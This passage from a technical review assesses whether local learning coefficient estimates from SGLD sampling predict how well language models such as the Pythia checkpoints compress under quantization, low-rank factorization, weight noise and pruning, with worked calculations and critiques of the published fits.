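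A longer chain may not improve the estimate if it moves to a different kind of minimum. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies the low-temperature limit of the continuous-time version of SGLD, without localization and started at a point of zero loss. He derives a candidate for the limiting motion along the set of zero-loss weights, and this motion is strongly biased toward points with a lower LLC.

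For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a path that starts at (0, ½), where λ is ½, should wander along the w₂ axis until it reaches the origin, then move to the w₁ axis, where λ is ¼, and stay there. An unlocalized chain that ran long enough would therefore return the wrong LLC for its starting point. Larsson has not proved that the motion converges to this limit and does not test the estimator, but his result casts doubt on the advice of Lau and colleagues that too many steps only waste time. That advice is safe only if γ is large enough to keep the chain near w*.

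### Checkpoints that are not minima

The estimator subtracts the loss at w*, which makes sense only if w* is a local minimum. Researchers often apply it to checkpoints from the middle of training, where the loss still slopes downhill. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives the estimate for an exactly linear loss with gradient g, which in the notation used here is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a gradient of norm 3 gives −27.

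Negative estimates are at least easy to recognize as errors. If a network also has many curved directions, the slope may lower the estimate but leave it positive, so the result looks normal. In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand. They say these were too rare to affect the curves.

Imai (2019) avoids the baseline by using the variance of the loss. The variance of the gamma distribution is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)² also gives λ. In practice, each loss is computed on a small batch, which adds noise unrelated to the weights. Cai's method evaluates the loss on several fresh batches at each sampled point, estimates the noise from the spread of those losses, and subtracts it.

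On small networks trained on MNIST, noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. The corrected estimate fell and later rose again in all five training runs, while the raw variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100. The drop and rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of run and localization strength.

The correction removes only the noise in the loss evaluations, not errors in the sampling. A slope in the loss also still affects the result. For the linear loss, the variance version gives +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is the same size as before but has the opposite sign.

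Comparing the original estimate with the variance version takes little compute and tests whether the estimate counts directions or measures curvature. In a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h adds ½f to the original estimate, where f = nβh/(nβh + γ), but only ½f² to the variance version. The two agree when h is far above γ/(nβ) in every constrained direction. With nβ = 30, γ = 300 and h = 1, the direction adds 0.045 and 0.004 respectively. A chain that has not converged can also make the two disagree, so disagreement shows only that one of the assumptions fails.

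### Which comparisons the evidence supports

Comparisons of one model at different points in training have the most support, provided that the sampler settings stay fixed. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reach a goal on a small grid. The agent's behavior improved in steps, and the estimated LLC rose in steps at the same times. Such a rise shows that perturbing the weights raises the loss more than before. To attribute it to λ, we would also have to rule out a change in total curvature, weight scale or the gradient.

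Two tests give reasons for caution about linking the estimate to a network's internal mechanisms. Ji and colleagues compared total curvature and the number of constrained directions with the effects of removing components on how well Pythia-1B closes nested brackets, at all 154 checkpoints. Changes in total curvature tracked changes in these effects with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, but much of this was a trend shared across the whole model. The number of constrained directions was more specific to each component. It tracked causal changes across components, but not the growth of a component already in the bracket-matching circuit.

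An informal test posted online used a toy network that compresses sparse features into two dimensions. Only about a quarter of 20 random seeds showed the expected sudden jump in rank. The estimated LLC was elevated when a clean jump occurred, but it drifted about three times as much in a setting with no jump. A change in the LLC by itself is therefore weak evidence that a new circuit has formed.

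Lau and colleagues also recommend comparing networks that share an architecture and dataset, and they used the same sampler settings for all networks when comparing, for example, different learning rates. The estimates were stable across 80 training runs on MNIST and 10 runs of a small language model, so random seeds matter little, but a systematic error from the sampler settings would also be consistent across runs. A lower estimate could still reflect lower curvature instead of a lower LLC.

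Comparisons across model sizes have much weaker support. The calibration on linear networks worked across sizes only when each size class had its own settings, and there are no exact LLC values for transformers to guide the choice of settings. If the settings are fixed, γ may confine a large network's weights tightly relative to their size and a small network's weights loosely, and the step size may suit only one of the two. Absolute LLC estimates are reliable only for deep linear networks and other small models whose exact LLC is known.

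The most useful comparison for compression would hold the architecture fixed, repeat each LLC estimate at several values of nβ and γ, and measure Tr(H) for each network. If the ranking of networks by LLC stays the same across settings and still predicts compressibility among networks with similar Tr(H), curvature alone can't explain the relation between LLC and compressibility.

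## Quantization against the LLC across training checkpoints of the Pythia models

LLC estimates are most trustworthy when used to compare one model with itself at different points in training, as Urdshals and colleagues do in their main experiment. They estimated the LLC of language models at successive stages of training and measured how coarsely they could round the weights at each stage before the loss rose by a fixed amount.

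### The models and the rounding scheme

Pythia is a family of transformers released with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved throughout training. Every Pythia model was trained on the same text in the same order, from a public collection called the Pile. Urdshals and colleagues used nine sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. Before rounding any weights, they folded the layer-normalization weights, which rescale signals between layers, into the linear layers that follow. This leaves the network's function unchanged.

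The rounding grid is symmetric around zero. For an even number n_q and a clipping range m, the spacing is

Δ = m / (n_q/2 − 1).

Quantization first clips the weights to the range [−m, m], then rounds each one to the nearest multiple of Δ. With m = 1 and n_q = 16, the spacing Δ is 1/7, so a weight of 0.4 becomes 3/7 and a weight of 1.7 becomes 1. The grid has n_q − 1 distinct values because its two halves share the zero. Urdshals and colleagues count log₂ n_q bits per weight, which is 4 bits for n_q = 16. Since n_q can be any even number, they can locate the critical level more precisely than by testing only whole bit widths.

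A larger m cuts off fewer of the largest weights but makes the spacing coarser. Urdshals and colleagues searched for the m that gave the quantized model the lowest loss.

They then plotted the loss increase against n_q, set the tolerance at 0.5 nats because the curves had a knee at about that value, and recorded n_q* for each checkpoint. A rise of 0.5 nats per token lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 39%, which is a large drop for a deployed model.

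To estimate the LLC, they ran preconditioned SGLD on blocks of 2,048 tokens from the Pile, with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. Each estimate used four chains and batches of 32 blocks, and they computed the baseline loss at the trained weights from eight batches. The chains ran for only 200 steps on models below a billion weights and 100 steps on larger ones, but one estimate for the largest model still took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end data-center GPU.

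### The fits and the missing points

The critical level n_q* rose with the estimated LLC during training, and the relation was nearly linear over a large range of checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model and report an R² (the share of the variation in n_q* that the line accounts for) of at least 0.98 across a wide range of model sizes.

They left out three sets of points:

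- They used no checkpoints after step 90,000, because the original training runs seemed unstable there.
- They dropped step 90,000 itself for the 14M and 70M models, where their quantization algorithm failed. For the 14M model they suspect unstable training, which also produced a very large LLC estimate.
- They plotted some of the remaining checkpoints as transparent points and kept them out of the linear fits.

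The paper gives no rule for choosing the transparent points. If the curve bends at the ends and the fit covers only the middle, the selection itself would produce a high R². The fits therefore show that the relation is close to linear over a long stretch of training, but not over all of it.

Urdshals and colleagues found curves of similar shape at other tolerances. They also tried a cruder quantizer that sets m to the largest absolute weight. With it, n_q* still increased with the LLC, but the linear fits were worse. They suggest that choosing m to minimize the loss probes the landscape near the trained weights better. A simpler reason may be that a single extreme weight sets the cruder grid's spacing. If one weight is 10 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, the grid needs about ten times as many levels for the same spacing as it would without that weight. Such outliers may come and go during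 training.

### Straight lines and the formula

The formula for bits per weight makes log₂ n_q* linear in the LLC, while the lines were fitted to n_q* itself. An R² of 0.98 isn't enough to tell which form is right. Unless credited to someone, the calculations below are this report's own and assume evenly spaced points without noise.

| True relation between n_q* and the LLC | Range covered | R² of a straight-line fit |
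|---|---|---|
| Exponential | n_q* triples | 0.980 |
| Exponential | n_q* quadruples | 0.969 |
| Square root | LLC grows fourfold | 0.993 |
| Square root | LLC grows tenfold | 0.983 |

The volume formula gives an exponential curve, and rounding a quadratic loss of fixed curvature gives a square-root curve. Either could produce the reported fits over a moderate range. A better test would be to fit both n_q* and log₂ n_q* to all the checkpoints, including the transparent ones.

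The size of the effect is a more serious problem for the formula, which gives the 6.9B model only about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ bits per weight. By comparison, in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) rounded Pythia models with a separate grid for each output channel of a weight matrix. The loss on mathematics, code and question answering increased greatly at 3 bits per weight but only slightly from 4 bits upward.

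Even if the formula omits a constant and only the change with the LLC matters, as Urdshals and colleagues could reply, the predicted change is far too small to detect. If the estimated LLC of the 6.9B model doubled from 300 to 600, the formula would raise n_q* by three parts in a hundred million, whereas the quantizer's n_q moves in steps of two.

Underestimated LLCs can't explain this either. The formula never gives more than half a bit per weight at this tolerance, so it can't multiply n_q* by more than √2. Any increase in n_q* of more than 41% during training therefore has to come from something the formula leaves out, such as the constant factor c in the volume law.

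The tolerance is also too large for the leading term to be very informative. Just converting it from 0.5 nats to 0.72 bits lowers log₂(1/ε) from 1 to 0.47, which more than halves the predicted bits. The theorem's code treats each block of text as one data point, and its best tolerance is about λ/n. By step 90,000 the models had seen about 92 million blocks, so for an LLC of 300 the best tolerance would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats per block. The tolerance of 0.5 nats per token is 1,024 nats per block.

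The LLC estimates describe the landscape at yet another loss level. An estimate of 300 implies an average loss increase of 10 nats, which is 20 times the tolerance used for quantization.

The curves look similar at different tolerances, which Urdshals and colleagues offer as a sign of robustness, but this similarity fits poorly with the formula. Under the formula, the slope of log₂ n_q* against the LLC should double when the tolerance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and it should be zero at a tolerance of 1. The quadratic calculation would explain the similarity, because changing the tolerance multiplies every n_q* by the same factor and doesn't change the shape of the curve. So would a loss that rises sharply once n_q drops below the knee, because a range of tolerances would then give almost the same n_q*.

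### Training time as the common cause

In all but the three smallest models, the estimated LLC rises smoothly over training. Urdshals and colleagues also plot n_q* against the training step and find curves much like those against the LLC. They say this is expected, since the LLC increases during training. The step number might therefore predict n_q* as well as the LLC does, but they report no R² for such a fit.

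Other researchers had already found that quantization does more damage later in training, though they did not estimate the LLC. In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), the loss increase from quantizing Pythia checkpoints grows as D^0.53, where D is the number of training tokens. That analysis stops at step 98,000, or about 206 billion tokens, because the training data probably starts to repeat after that.

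This power law gives a rough estimate of how n_q* should change. Between steps 2,000 and 90,000 the token count grows 45-fold, so the loss increase at a fixed precision grows 7.6-fold. For a quadratic loss, the increase is proportional to 1/n_q², so keeping it at the tolerance requires about 2.75 (√7.6) times as many levels. Under the volume formula, the number of levels grows by a factor of at most 1.41.

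A shared upward trend can produce fits as good as the reported ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that the estimated LLC grew with the logarithm of the step number for reasons unrelated to rounding. With checkpoints evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and n_q* growing 2.75-fold as a power of the step number, a straight line relating n_q* to the LLC would have an R² of 0.983.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) describes the same trend in a separate set of models. At every model size, post-training quantization did more harm to models trained on more data, and with enough data, the quantized model could end up with a higher loss than one trained on less. Its rounding scheme is equivalent to the cruder quantizer of Urdshals and colleagues, so the trend doesn't depend on optimizing m.

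For a fixed amount of data, larger models in that study lost less from quantization. This agrees loosely with the volume formula, in which bits per weight depend on λ/d. The Pythia models' estimated LLCs stay in the hundreds while the weight count grows almost 500-fold, so λ/d falls steeply with size. But Urdshals and colleagues changed the SGLD step size with model size, so the estimates for different sizes may not be comparable.

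The amount of training may not be the underlying cause either. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) trained a transformer with 160 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. It also branched off a cooldown, a final phase in which the learning rate falls, from several points starting at 12 billion tokens. After cooldown, the error from 4-bit quantization was about the same for every token budget, although error spikes appeared during training. This conflicts with the idea that more training tokens always make quantization more harmful, and it suggests that the learning rate and other features of the training process are responsible.

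Those cooled-down models would test the LLC well, because they separate the amount of training data from the damage done by quantization. If their estimated LLCs were nearly equal, the LLC would track compressibility in a case where the token count does not. If the LLC kept rising with the token count, the Pythia correlation would look like a side effect of the training schedule.

The same researchers measured the effect of 3-bit quantization on the language model SmolLM3 after each later stage of training. The resulting performance loss shrank after the context-extension stage, grew after mid-training, and shrank again through instruction fine-tuning and preference training. Because the loss both fell and rose, another measure would be much less likely to match it by chance than to match a steady rise.

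The three smallest Pythia models are the best place to check whether n_q* and the LLC move together beyond their overall rise during training, because their LLC estimates don't rise smoothly. If n_q* dipped at the same checkpoints as the LLC, training time alone could not explain the relation. A high R² over selected checkpoints doesn't show whether the dips match, because the overall rise accounts for most of the variation. One could fit a smooth curve in the step number to each quantity, subtract it, and check whether the residuals are correlated.

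All nine runs saw the same documents in the same order, so differences in training text can't explain differences between model sizes. But the experiment includes only one run of each size. Any effect of that shared sequence on the LLC or on n_q* might appear in all nine runs, so the nine curves are not independent confirmations.

The 2,000-step model also has a higher loss than the 90,000-step model, and each n_q* is relative to the model's own starting loss. The experiment therefore doesn't show that, of two solutions with the same loss, the one with the lower LLC takes fewer bits.

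### Curvature on both axes

Curvature gives a more direct reason for the correlation. Two earlier results for a quadratic loss apply here. The critical level is R√(Tr(H)/24ε) for weights covering a range of width R, and with these sampler settings the equilibrium estimate λ̂ is about Tr(H)/20 if nearly all directions have curvatures far below 10. Together they give

n_q* ≈ R √(5λ̂ / 6ε).

At ε = 0.5 and λ̂ = 300, this gives about 22 levels (4.5 bits per weight) for a range of width 1, and about 7 levels for a range of width 0.3. These ranges are illustrative, and a loss increase of 0.5 nats may lie outside the region where the loss is quadratic. The result, which does not use the true LLC, is still close to the precision that real quantizers need, whereas the volume formula is off by seven or eight orders of magnitude.

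The chains are also short, which strengthens this explanation. The last column of the next table gives the value of the earlier convergence formula, 1 − exp(−γηT) for a weight that doesn't affect the loss, at the settings Urdshals and colleagues list. The formula doesn't account for preconditioning.

| Model size | SGLD step size η | Steps per chain | Share of equilibrium variance, flat direction |
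|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 10⁻³ | 200 | 100% |
| 31M and 70M | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 100% |
| 160M and 410M | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 99.8% |
| 1B and 1.4B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 59% |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 26% |
| 6.9B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9% |

In the largest model, neither the pull toward the trained weights nor a moderate slope in the loss has had time to affect the weights much. The weights have drifted by random amounts of similar size, and the estimate is proportional to the average loss increase from this drift. Rounding also moves the weights by small, nearly random amounts of similar size. Both methods therefore measure the model's sensitivity to random weight changes, so their results should rise together whether or not the true LLC changes.

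The actual chains used preconditioning, so they may have come closer to equilibrium than the table suggests, and their noise varied in size across weights. The percentages only indicate that the estimates for small and large models may not measure the same thing.

The correlation is mainly valuable as evidence about the theory, so it matters whether the LLC estimate responds to degeneracy or to curvature. The distinction might not matter to an engineer if a sampling run that took little compute could predict how coarsely a model can be rounded. But the run takes substantial compute for the largest model, and quantizing the model directly gives the answer without it.

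The clipping range m also affects n_q*, and it has no counterpart in the LLC. Urdshals and colleagues apply one value of m to every weight in the network. If weight sizes differ between layers, a single grid suits some layers badly. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect when groups of weights shared a scale. The loss increase grew with group size at 3 bits but stayed near zero at 4 and 5 bits. A change in how evenly weight sizes are spread could therefore change n_q* during training without changing the LLC.

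### What Urdshals and colleagues claim

Urdshals and colleagues list the unrealistically small LLC estimates among the "serious problems" of current practice, along with gaps in SGLD theory and an incomplete understanding of temperature. They say the main limitations of their framework are sensitivity to the sampler settings and the likely gap between estimated and true LLCs. They present the correlation as an independent check that the estimates capture something meaningful about complexity in models of up to 6.9 billion weights, not as a calibrated law for predicting the number of bits.

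They regard β = 1/ln n as the only theoretically justified inverse temperature, but found it too small for stable sampling. The rule also doesn't specify n. If n is the batch size of 32, nβ is 9, and an LLC estimate of 300 would mean an average loss increase of 33 nats. If n is the 92 million blocks seen by step 90,000, nβ is about 5 million. They use nβ = 30, a practical choice between these extremes. They compare checkpoints only within one model and with fixed settings, hypothesizing that temperature then doesn't distort the comparison. This is a reasonable precaution, but growing curvature could still cause the estimate to rise.

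The paper concludes that the LLC "provides a principled measure of compressibility", which is stronger than its stated limitations support. Every fit uses the estimated LLC, and the formula that links the true LLC to rounding gets the magnitude wrong. The paper, from a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, also suggests that future work might bound the information needed to transmit a model's capabilities, which would help in deciding how closely to guard its weights. Such a bound requires absolute values, which a correlation within one training run can't supply.

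The paper is a preprint, and two of its five authors, Edmund Lau and Daniel Murfet, also helped develop the LLC estimator, so the estimator's validation on large transformers comes partly from people who designed it. An independent group could start from the Pythia measurements of Cheng and colleagues, who varied model size and training stage separately. Cheng and colleagues predict the loss from quantization for held-out models with the median of the other models at the same bit width, ignoring the model's size, training tokens and initial loss. LLC estimates for the same models would show whether the coefficient predicts this loss better than the median does.

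## Low-rank factorization, noise and pruning against the LLC

The LLC doesn't depend on the compression method, so if a low LLC makes a network easy to compress, other methods should rank the Pythia checkpoints in roughly the same order as rounding does. In their appendix, Urdshals and colleagues tried replacing weight matrices with low-rank products, adding noise to the weights, and removing attention heads. They used the same checkpoints and LLC estimates as for rounding, and again focused on a tolerance of 0.5 nats.

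### Truncated singular value decomposition

A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each a column times a row times a non-negative number called a singular value. Truncation keeps only the n terms with the largest singular values. For a matrix with d₁ rows and d₂ columns, the kept terms take n(d₁ + d₂ + 1) numbers instead of d₁d₂. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, 100 terms take a fifth of the original space, but 500 terms take slightly more than the original, so truncation saves space only if it discards more than half of the singular values.

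Urdshals and colleagues did not factorize the first and last layers or the embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back. They also never factorized two consecutive layers. These rules exclude more than half of the layers, so a compressed model always keeps more than half of its weights. In the smallest Pythia models, the embedding matrices hold most of the weights, so the fraction kept is always close to 1.

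Urdshals and colleagues recorded the critical compression fraction, the share of weights left when the excess loss reaches the tolerance. A higher fraction means a less compressible model. The fraction mostly rose with the estimated LLC, but for the 6.9B model it flattened late in training. They suggest this may be because the knee in the late checkpoints' loss curves is at 1 to 1.5 nats, well above the tolerance.

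Truncation is more independent of the LLC estimate than rounding is, because it moves the weights in specific directions that depend on the matrix, while rounding and the SGLD sampler move them almost at random. The looser match between truncation and the LLC suggests that part of the close fit for rounding comes from the similarity between rounding and the sampler.

### Absolute and relative noise

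Urdshals and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights in two ways. Absolute noise has the same standard deviation σ for every weight, while relative noise has a standard deviation of σ times the weight's size. For each, they recorded the critical σ at which the loss rises by the tolerance, so a lower critical σ means a more sensitive model.

For absolute noise and a quadratic loss, the critical σ has a simple formula. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) reviews the expansion behind it, which follows a 1995 analysis by Bishop. The term proportional to the noise averages to zero, and the next term averages to ½σ²Tr(H), where H is the Hessian. Setting this equal to ε gives

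σ* = √(2ε / Tr(H)).

With absolute noise, σ* therefore depends on total curvature. One direction of curvature 100 lowers σ* as much as 100 directions of curvature 1, although λ is ½ in the first case and 50 in the second.

Cheng and colleagues expanded the loss to second order in the change that compression makes to a model's outputs. The formula's median error was under 5% when the loss changed by less than about 0.1 nats, but it passed 20% by 0.25 nats, so the formula is only a rough guide for a change of 0.5 nats.

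In the Pythia models, the critical σ for relative noise largely fell as the estimated LLC rose, as the theory predicts. Urdshals and colleagues call the picture for absolute noise "more complicated" and suspect that changes in weight size during training are the cause.

The quadratic calculation supports this suspicion. Rounding to a grid of step D raises the loss as much as absolute noise with σ = D/√12, so for weights covering a range R,

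n_q* = R / (√12 σ*).

If n_q* follows the LLC closely but σ* does not, the range R must be changing too, or the loss is far from quadratic.

The absolute-noise result also weakens the explanation based on curvature alone. If the LLC estimate were Tr(H)/20, σ* would be √(ε/(10λ̂)), which falls smoothly from 0.018 at an estimate of 150 to 0.013 at 300. The results don't follow this curve, so the estimate must depend on something else as well. One possible cause is the preconditioned sampler, which moves some weights further than others, so their curvatures affect the estimate unequally.

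An advantage of relative noise over absolute noise is that, like the LLC, it is unaffected by how the scale is divided between layers. In the linear network with weights a and b and excess loss (ab − 6)², λ is ½ at both (2, 3) and (1, 6). At a tolerance of 0.01, the critical relative σ is 0.012 at both points, while the critical absolute σ is 0.028 at the first and 0.016 at the second. This advantage matters for Pythia because folding in the layer-normalization weights changed the size of the other weights.

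The critical σ for relative noise still depends on curvature, since multiplying the loss by 100 cuts σ tenfold but leaves λ unchanged. Relative noise also never moves a weight that is exactly zero, however sharply the loss depends on that weight.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds noise to each layer equal to 0.9% to 2.5% of the overall size of that layer's weights. Repeating the Pythia test with noise scaled this way would show whether weight size explains the untidy result with absolute noise.

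*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) independently found that sensitivity to noise grows during training. Noise of a fixed magnitude raises a model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) by more as the number of pretraining tokens grows. Perplexity without noise falls over the same period, so the noise must also raise the loss by more. But the experiment doesn't include LLC estimates, and training time would explain the trend as well as the LLC would. The Pythia results have the same problem, because the critical σ and the critical compression fraction relate to the training step much as they do to the LLC.

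### Removing attention heads at random

The last test removed whole attention heads, the units that move information between token positions. Urdshals and colleagues set the weight matrices of a randomly chosen fraction of heads to zero. They then retrained the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate, holding the removed heads at zero, and recorded the lowest training loss reached. Several of the resulting curves were so rugged that the researchers did not compare critical fractions with the LLC.

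The procedure has several sources of noise and bias. If a few heads matter much more than the others, the loss depends on whether the random choice includes them. Taking the lowest of 1,000 noisy training losses also favors lucky batches. Retraining can improve a model for reasons unrelated to pruning, especially at the step-2,000 checkpoint, where 1,000 more steps increase total training by 50%. Retraining also changes the weights, so the LLC of the original weights doesn't describe the retrained network.

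*Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder, 2025) analyzes a more careful procedure without retraining. The algorithm replaces one weight at a time with a random value whose average equals the original weight. For quantization, it rounds up or down with probabilities that give this average. This cancels the first-order change in the loss on average, and the algorithm picks the weight for which the remaining change is smallest. The paper proves that good pruned and quantized versions of wide multilayer perceptrons exist, with no assumptions about the data. Zeroing a random head neither cancels the first-order change nor selects for a small remaining one, so its failure to give smooth curves is little evidence about the LLC.

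### What each compressor can exploit

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) treats two kinds of compressibility as separate properties of a weight matrix. If a few rows dominate, one can prune whole neurons, and if a few singular values dominate, one can use a low-rank approximation. Another invented example shows that neither property follows from the LLC.

Suppose a linear layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the excess loss is the sum of the squared differences between the current and trained weights. This model is regular, so λ is 5,000 for any trained matrix. The table gives the storage needed to reproduce three trained matrices exactly.

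| Trained matrix | λ | Numbers in a truncated SVD | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix | 5,000 | 20,100 | 100 |
| Every weight equal to 0.1 | 5,000 | 201 | 10,000 |
| Random weights, standard deviation 0.1 | 5,000 | 20,100 | 10,000 |

Pruning works very well on the identity matrix, and truncation works very well on the constant matrix. The noise tests can't distinguish the three matrices, because at a tolerance of 0.01 all of them allow absolute noise of 0.001 and relative noise of about 0.01. The LLC and the noise tests depend on the loss around the trained weights. Pruning and truncation also depend on the values of those weights, so a solution with a high LLC can have a short description.

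A compressor can also miss degeneracy. For example, if a layer with two inputs has the weight matrix diag(1, 3) and the second input is always zero, the 3 has no effect on the loss, so λ is 1 instead of 2. But a one-term truncated SVD and pruning by weight size both keep the 3 and discard the 1.

The number of bits a compressor needs to reach the tolerance is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. If its results don't follow the LLC, that may be because the compressor can't use the degeneracy. But if we explain every mismatch this way, no experiment could count against the theory.

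A fairer test would fix a set of compressors in advance, express all their results in total bits at the same tolerance, and compare the smallest total at each checkpoint with the LLC. The published Pythia results can't be compared this way because they are reported in different units (levels, fractions of weights and noise sizes). Noise sizes are the easiest to convert to bits, using a bits-back code.

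### A pruning formula with coefficients to refit

Cheng and colleagues give a more detailed picture of how compression loss varies with the method and the model. They pruned by magnitude, removing the smallest weights across the whole network without retraining. For the losses on mathematics and code they fitted

ΔL = A · ((1 − d)/0.3)^γ,

where ΔL is the rise in loss, d is the fraction of weights kept, and γ is a fitted exponent. The amplitude A is the predicted loss increase when 30% of the weights are gone. It is a linear function of the model's initial loss and the logarithms of its size and number of pretraining tokens.

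One fit of the rise in loss to a power of the fraction of weights pruned gave exponents of 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for code. A quadratic loss would give an exponent near 3 if all weights had the same curvature and their errors didn't interact. If pruning removes the smallest weights, a small fraction r of the total, the largest removed weight has a size proportional to r, so the mean square of the removed weights is proportional to r² and the total rise in loss to r³. For Gaussian weights, the effective exponent between 10% and 40% removed is 3.04. The exponent in this calculation comes from the distribution of weight sizes, not from λ. But exponents fitted to individual checkpoints ranged from 3.0 to 6.0 for mathematics, so the loss often rises more steeply than this calculation predicts.

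Cheng and colleagues fitted the formula to Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion weights. On four Pythia checkpoints not used in the fit, the formula's average error was 0.073 nats for mathematics and 0.104 for code. Fitting a separate regression for each density reduced the errors to 0.060 and 0.084 but took twice as many measurements. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the test on OLMo-2, another model family, and with Wanda, a pruning criterion that multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input. In the two-input example, Wanda would give the useless weight of 3 a score of zero.

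| Average error in nats | OLMo-2, math | OLMo-2, code | Pythia with Wanda, math | Pythia with Wanda, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, refitted | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Predicting no change in loss | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| Formula with the original Pythia coefficients | 0.724 | 1.883 | 0.186 | 0.199 |

The formula works well in both settings when its coefficients are refitted, but with the original coefficients it is much worse than assuming that pruning does no harm.

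The formula fails for question answering, where pruning sometimes lowers the loss. Removing 30% of Qwen3-4B's weights lowered it by 0.79 nats, compared with the 0.83 predicted from the slope of the loss at the trained weights. This means the trained weights are not at a minimum of the question-answering loss, so the LLC's definition doesn't apply.

### Can one number predict compressibility?

Different pruning criteria give very different results on the same weights. When Cheng and colleagues removed 70% of Gemma 3 4B's weights, the mathematics loss rose by 20.6 nats with magnitude pruning and by 2.1 with Wanda. By interpolation from their figures, Gemma must keep about 75% of its weights under magnitude pruning and 50% under Wanda to stay within a tolerance of 0.5 nats, compared with 57% and 43% for Qwen3-4B. (Wanda doesn't prune the embeddings, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable.)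 Qwen is more compressible under both criteria, but the gap is 18 points with magnitude pruning and 7 with Wanda.

A checkpoint's LLC doesn't depend on the pruning criterion, so the LLC alone can't predict these percentages. Each compression method needs at least its own calibration curve. The LLC could still rank checkpoints correctly within one model and one method, and the Pythia results for rounding, factorization and relative noise mostly support this.

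Cheng and colleagues did not estimate the LLC, so it is unknown whether it could replace the refitting between model families. The differences between families are large. With 70% of the weights kept, the mathematics loss rose by 0.01 nats for OLMo-3-32B and by 4.04 for Gemma-3-27B. LLC estimates are least reliable when compared across architectures, so the Pythia models would be an easier starting point. One could predict the amplitude A from the estimated LLC alone and check whether the errors are as small as when predicting it from size, initial loss and token count.

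Anyone who tries this should first check that the checkpoints contain different weights. Cheng and colleagues found that the published Pythia-2.8B checkpoints for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 contain identical weights. Urdshals and colleagues report that this model's LLC rises smoothly during training, so they presumably loaded different files.

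## Compressibility and the LLC when the training recipe changes

Both the estimated LLC and the number of levels needed for rounding rise as the Pythia models train, so training time alone could explain their correlation. We can control for training time by changing the training recipe instead. For example, we can train two networks on the same amount of text at different learning rates and check whether the one with the lower LLC also compresses better. So far, in separate experiments, one group has varied the recipes of language models and measured quantization error, and another has varied the recipe of an image classifier and estimated the LLC.

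### Learning rate and quantization error

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* measured quantization error in hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open language models, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. It quantized them to 3 and 4 bits per weight with GPTQ, a common method that rounds the weights so that each layer's outputs on sample text change as little as possible. The error is the relative increase in loss, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 nats is an error of 5%.

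SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, trained on about ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. Its quantization error rose early, stayed roughly level for the rest of that phase, and rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. In the OLMo 2 models, the error grew slowly while the learning rate fell slowly, then grew sharply during a short, steep decay at the end. Two other models behaved erratically, but their errors also rose as the learning rate fell.

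In the controlled experiments on the 160-million-weight transformer, higher peak learning rates consistently gave smaller quantization errors. Runs at 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar validation losses in full precision, but quantization raised the loss less in the 0.003 run. Higher learning rates also reduced the error in a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, which was trained on 250 billion tokens at each of four learning rates and then on 50 billion more while the learning rate decayed. Among networks with similar loss, stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, also reduced the error, but by less than a higher learning rate did.

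The final learning rate doesn't determine quantization error by itself. A cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a cosine curve, gave lower validation loss and quantization error than a constant rate followed by a cooldown. The cosine run had a much higher peak rate.

The size of the gradient doesn't determine the quantization error either. Gradients usually grow near the end of training, and a modified optimizer called AdamC suppresses much of this growth. AdamC also changed the overall size of the weights, but the quantization error was almost identical to that of the standard optimizer, AdamW. This pair of networks would be a good test of the LLC estimator, because a slope at the trained weights lowers the estimate, so the estimates could differ even though the networks are about equally compressible.

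### Averaging the weights

Averaging checkpoints reduces the noise in the weights without lowering the learning rate. The same study averaged the last five checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart, from a run with a constant learning rate. At full precision, the averaged network had a higher loss than networks that had gone through a cooldown, but at 3 bits per weight it had a lower loss than all of them.

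All these networks take the same number of bits at 3 bits per weight, so the averaged network, which has the lowest loss at that precision, gives the shortest two-part code for the text. The critical quantization level reflects only part of this advantage because it is measured relative to each network's own loss before quantization.

Averaging also helped in released models. The final OLMo 2 models with 7 billion or more weights average several networks that finished training on different data mixtures, and each average had a lower error than any of its components. The released SmolLM3 is a weighted average of a network from its last training stage (90%) and one from an earlier stage (10%), and it also had a lower error than either.

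### Curvature and weight size

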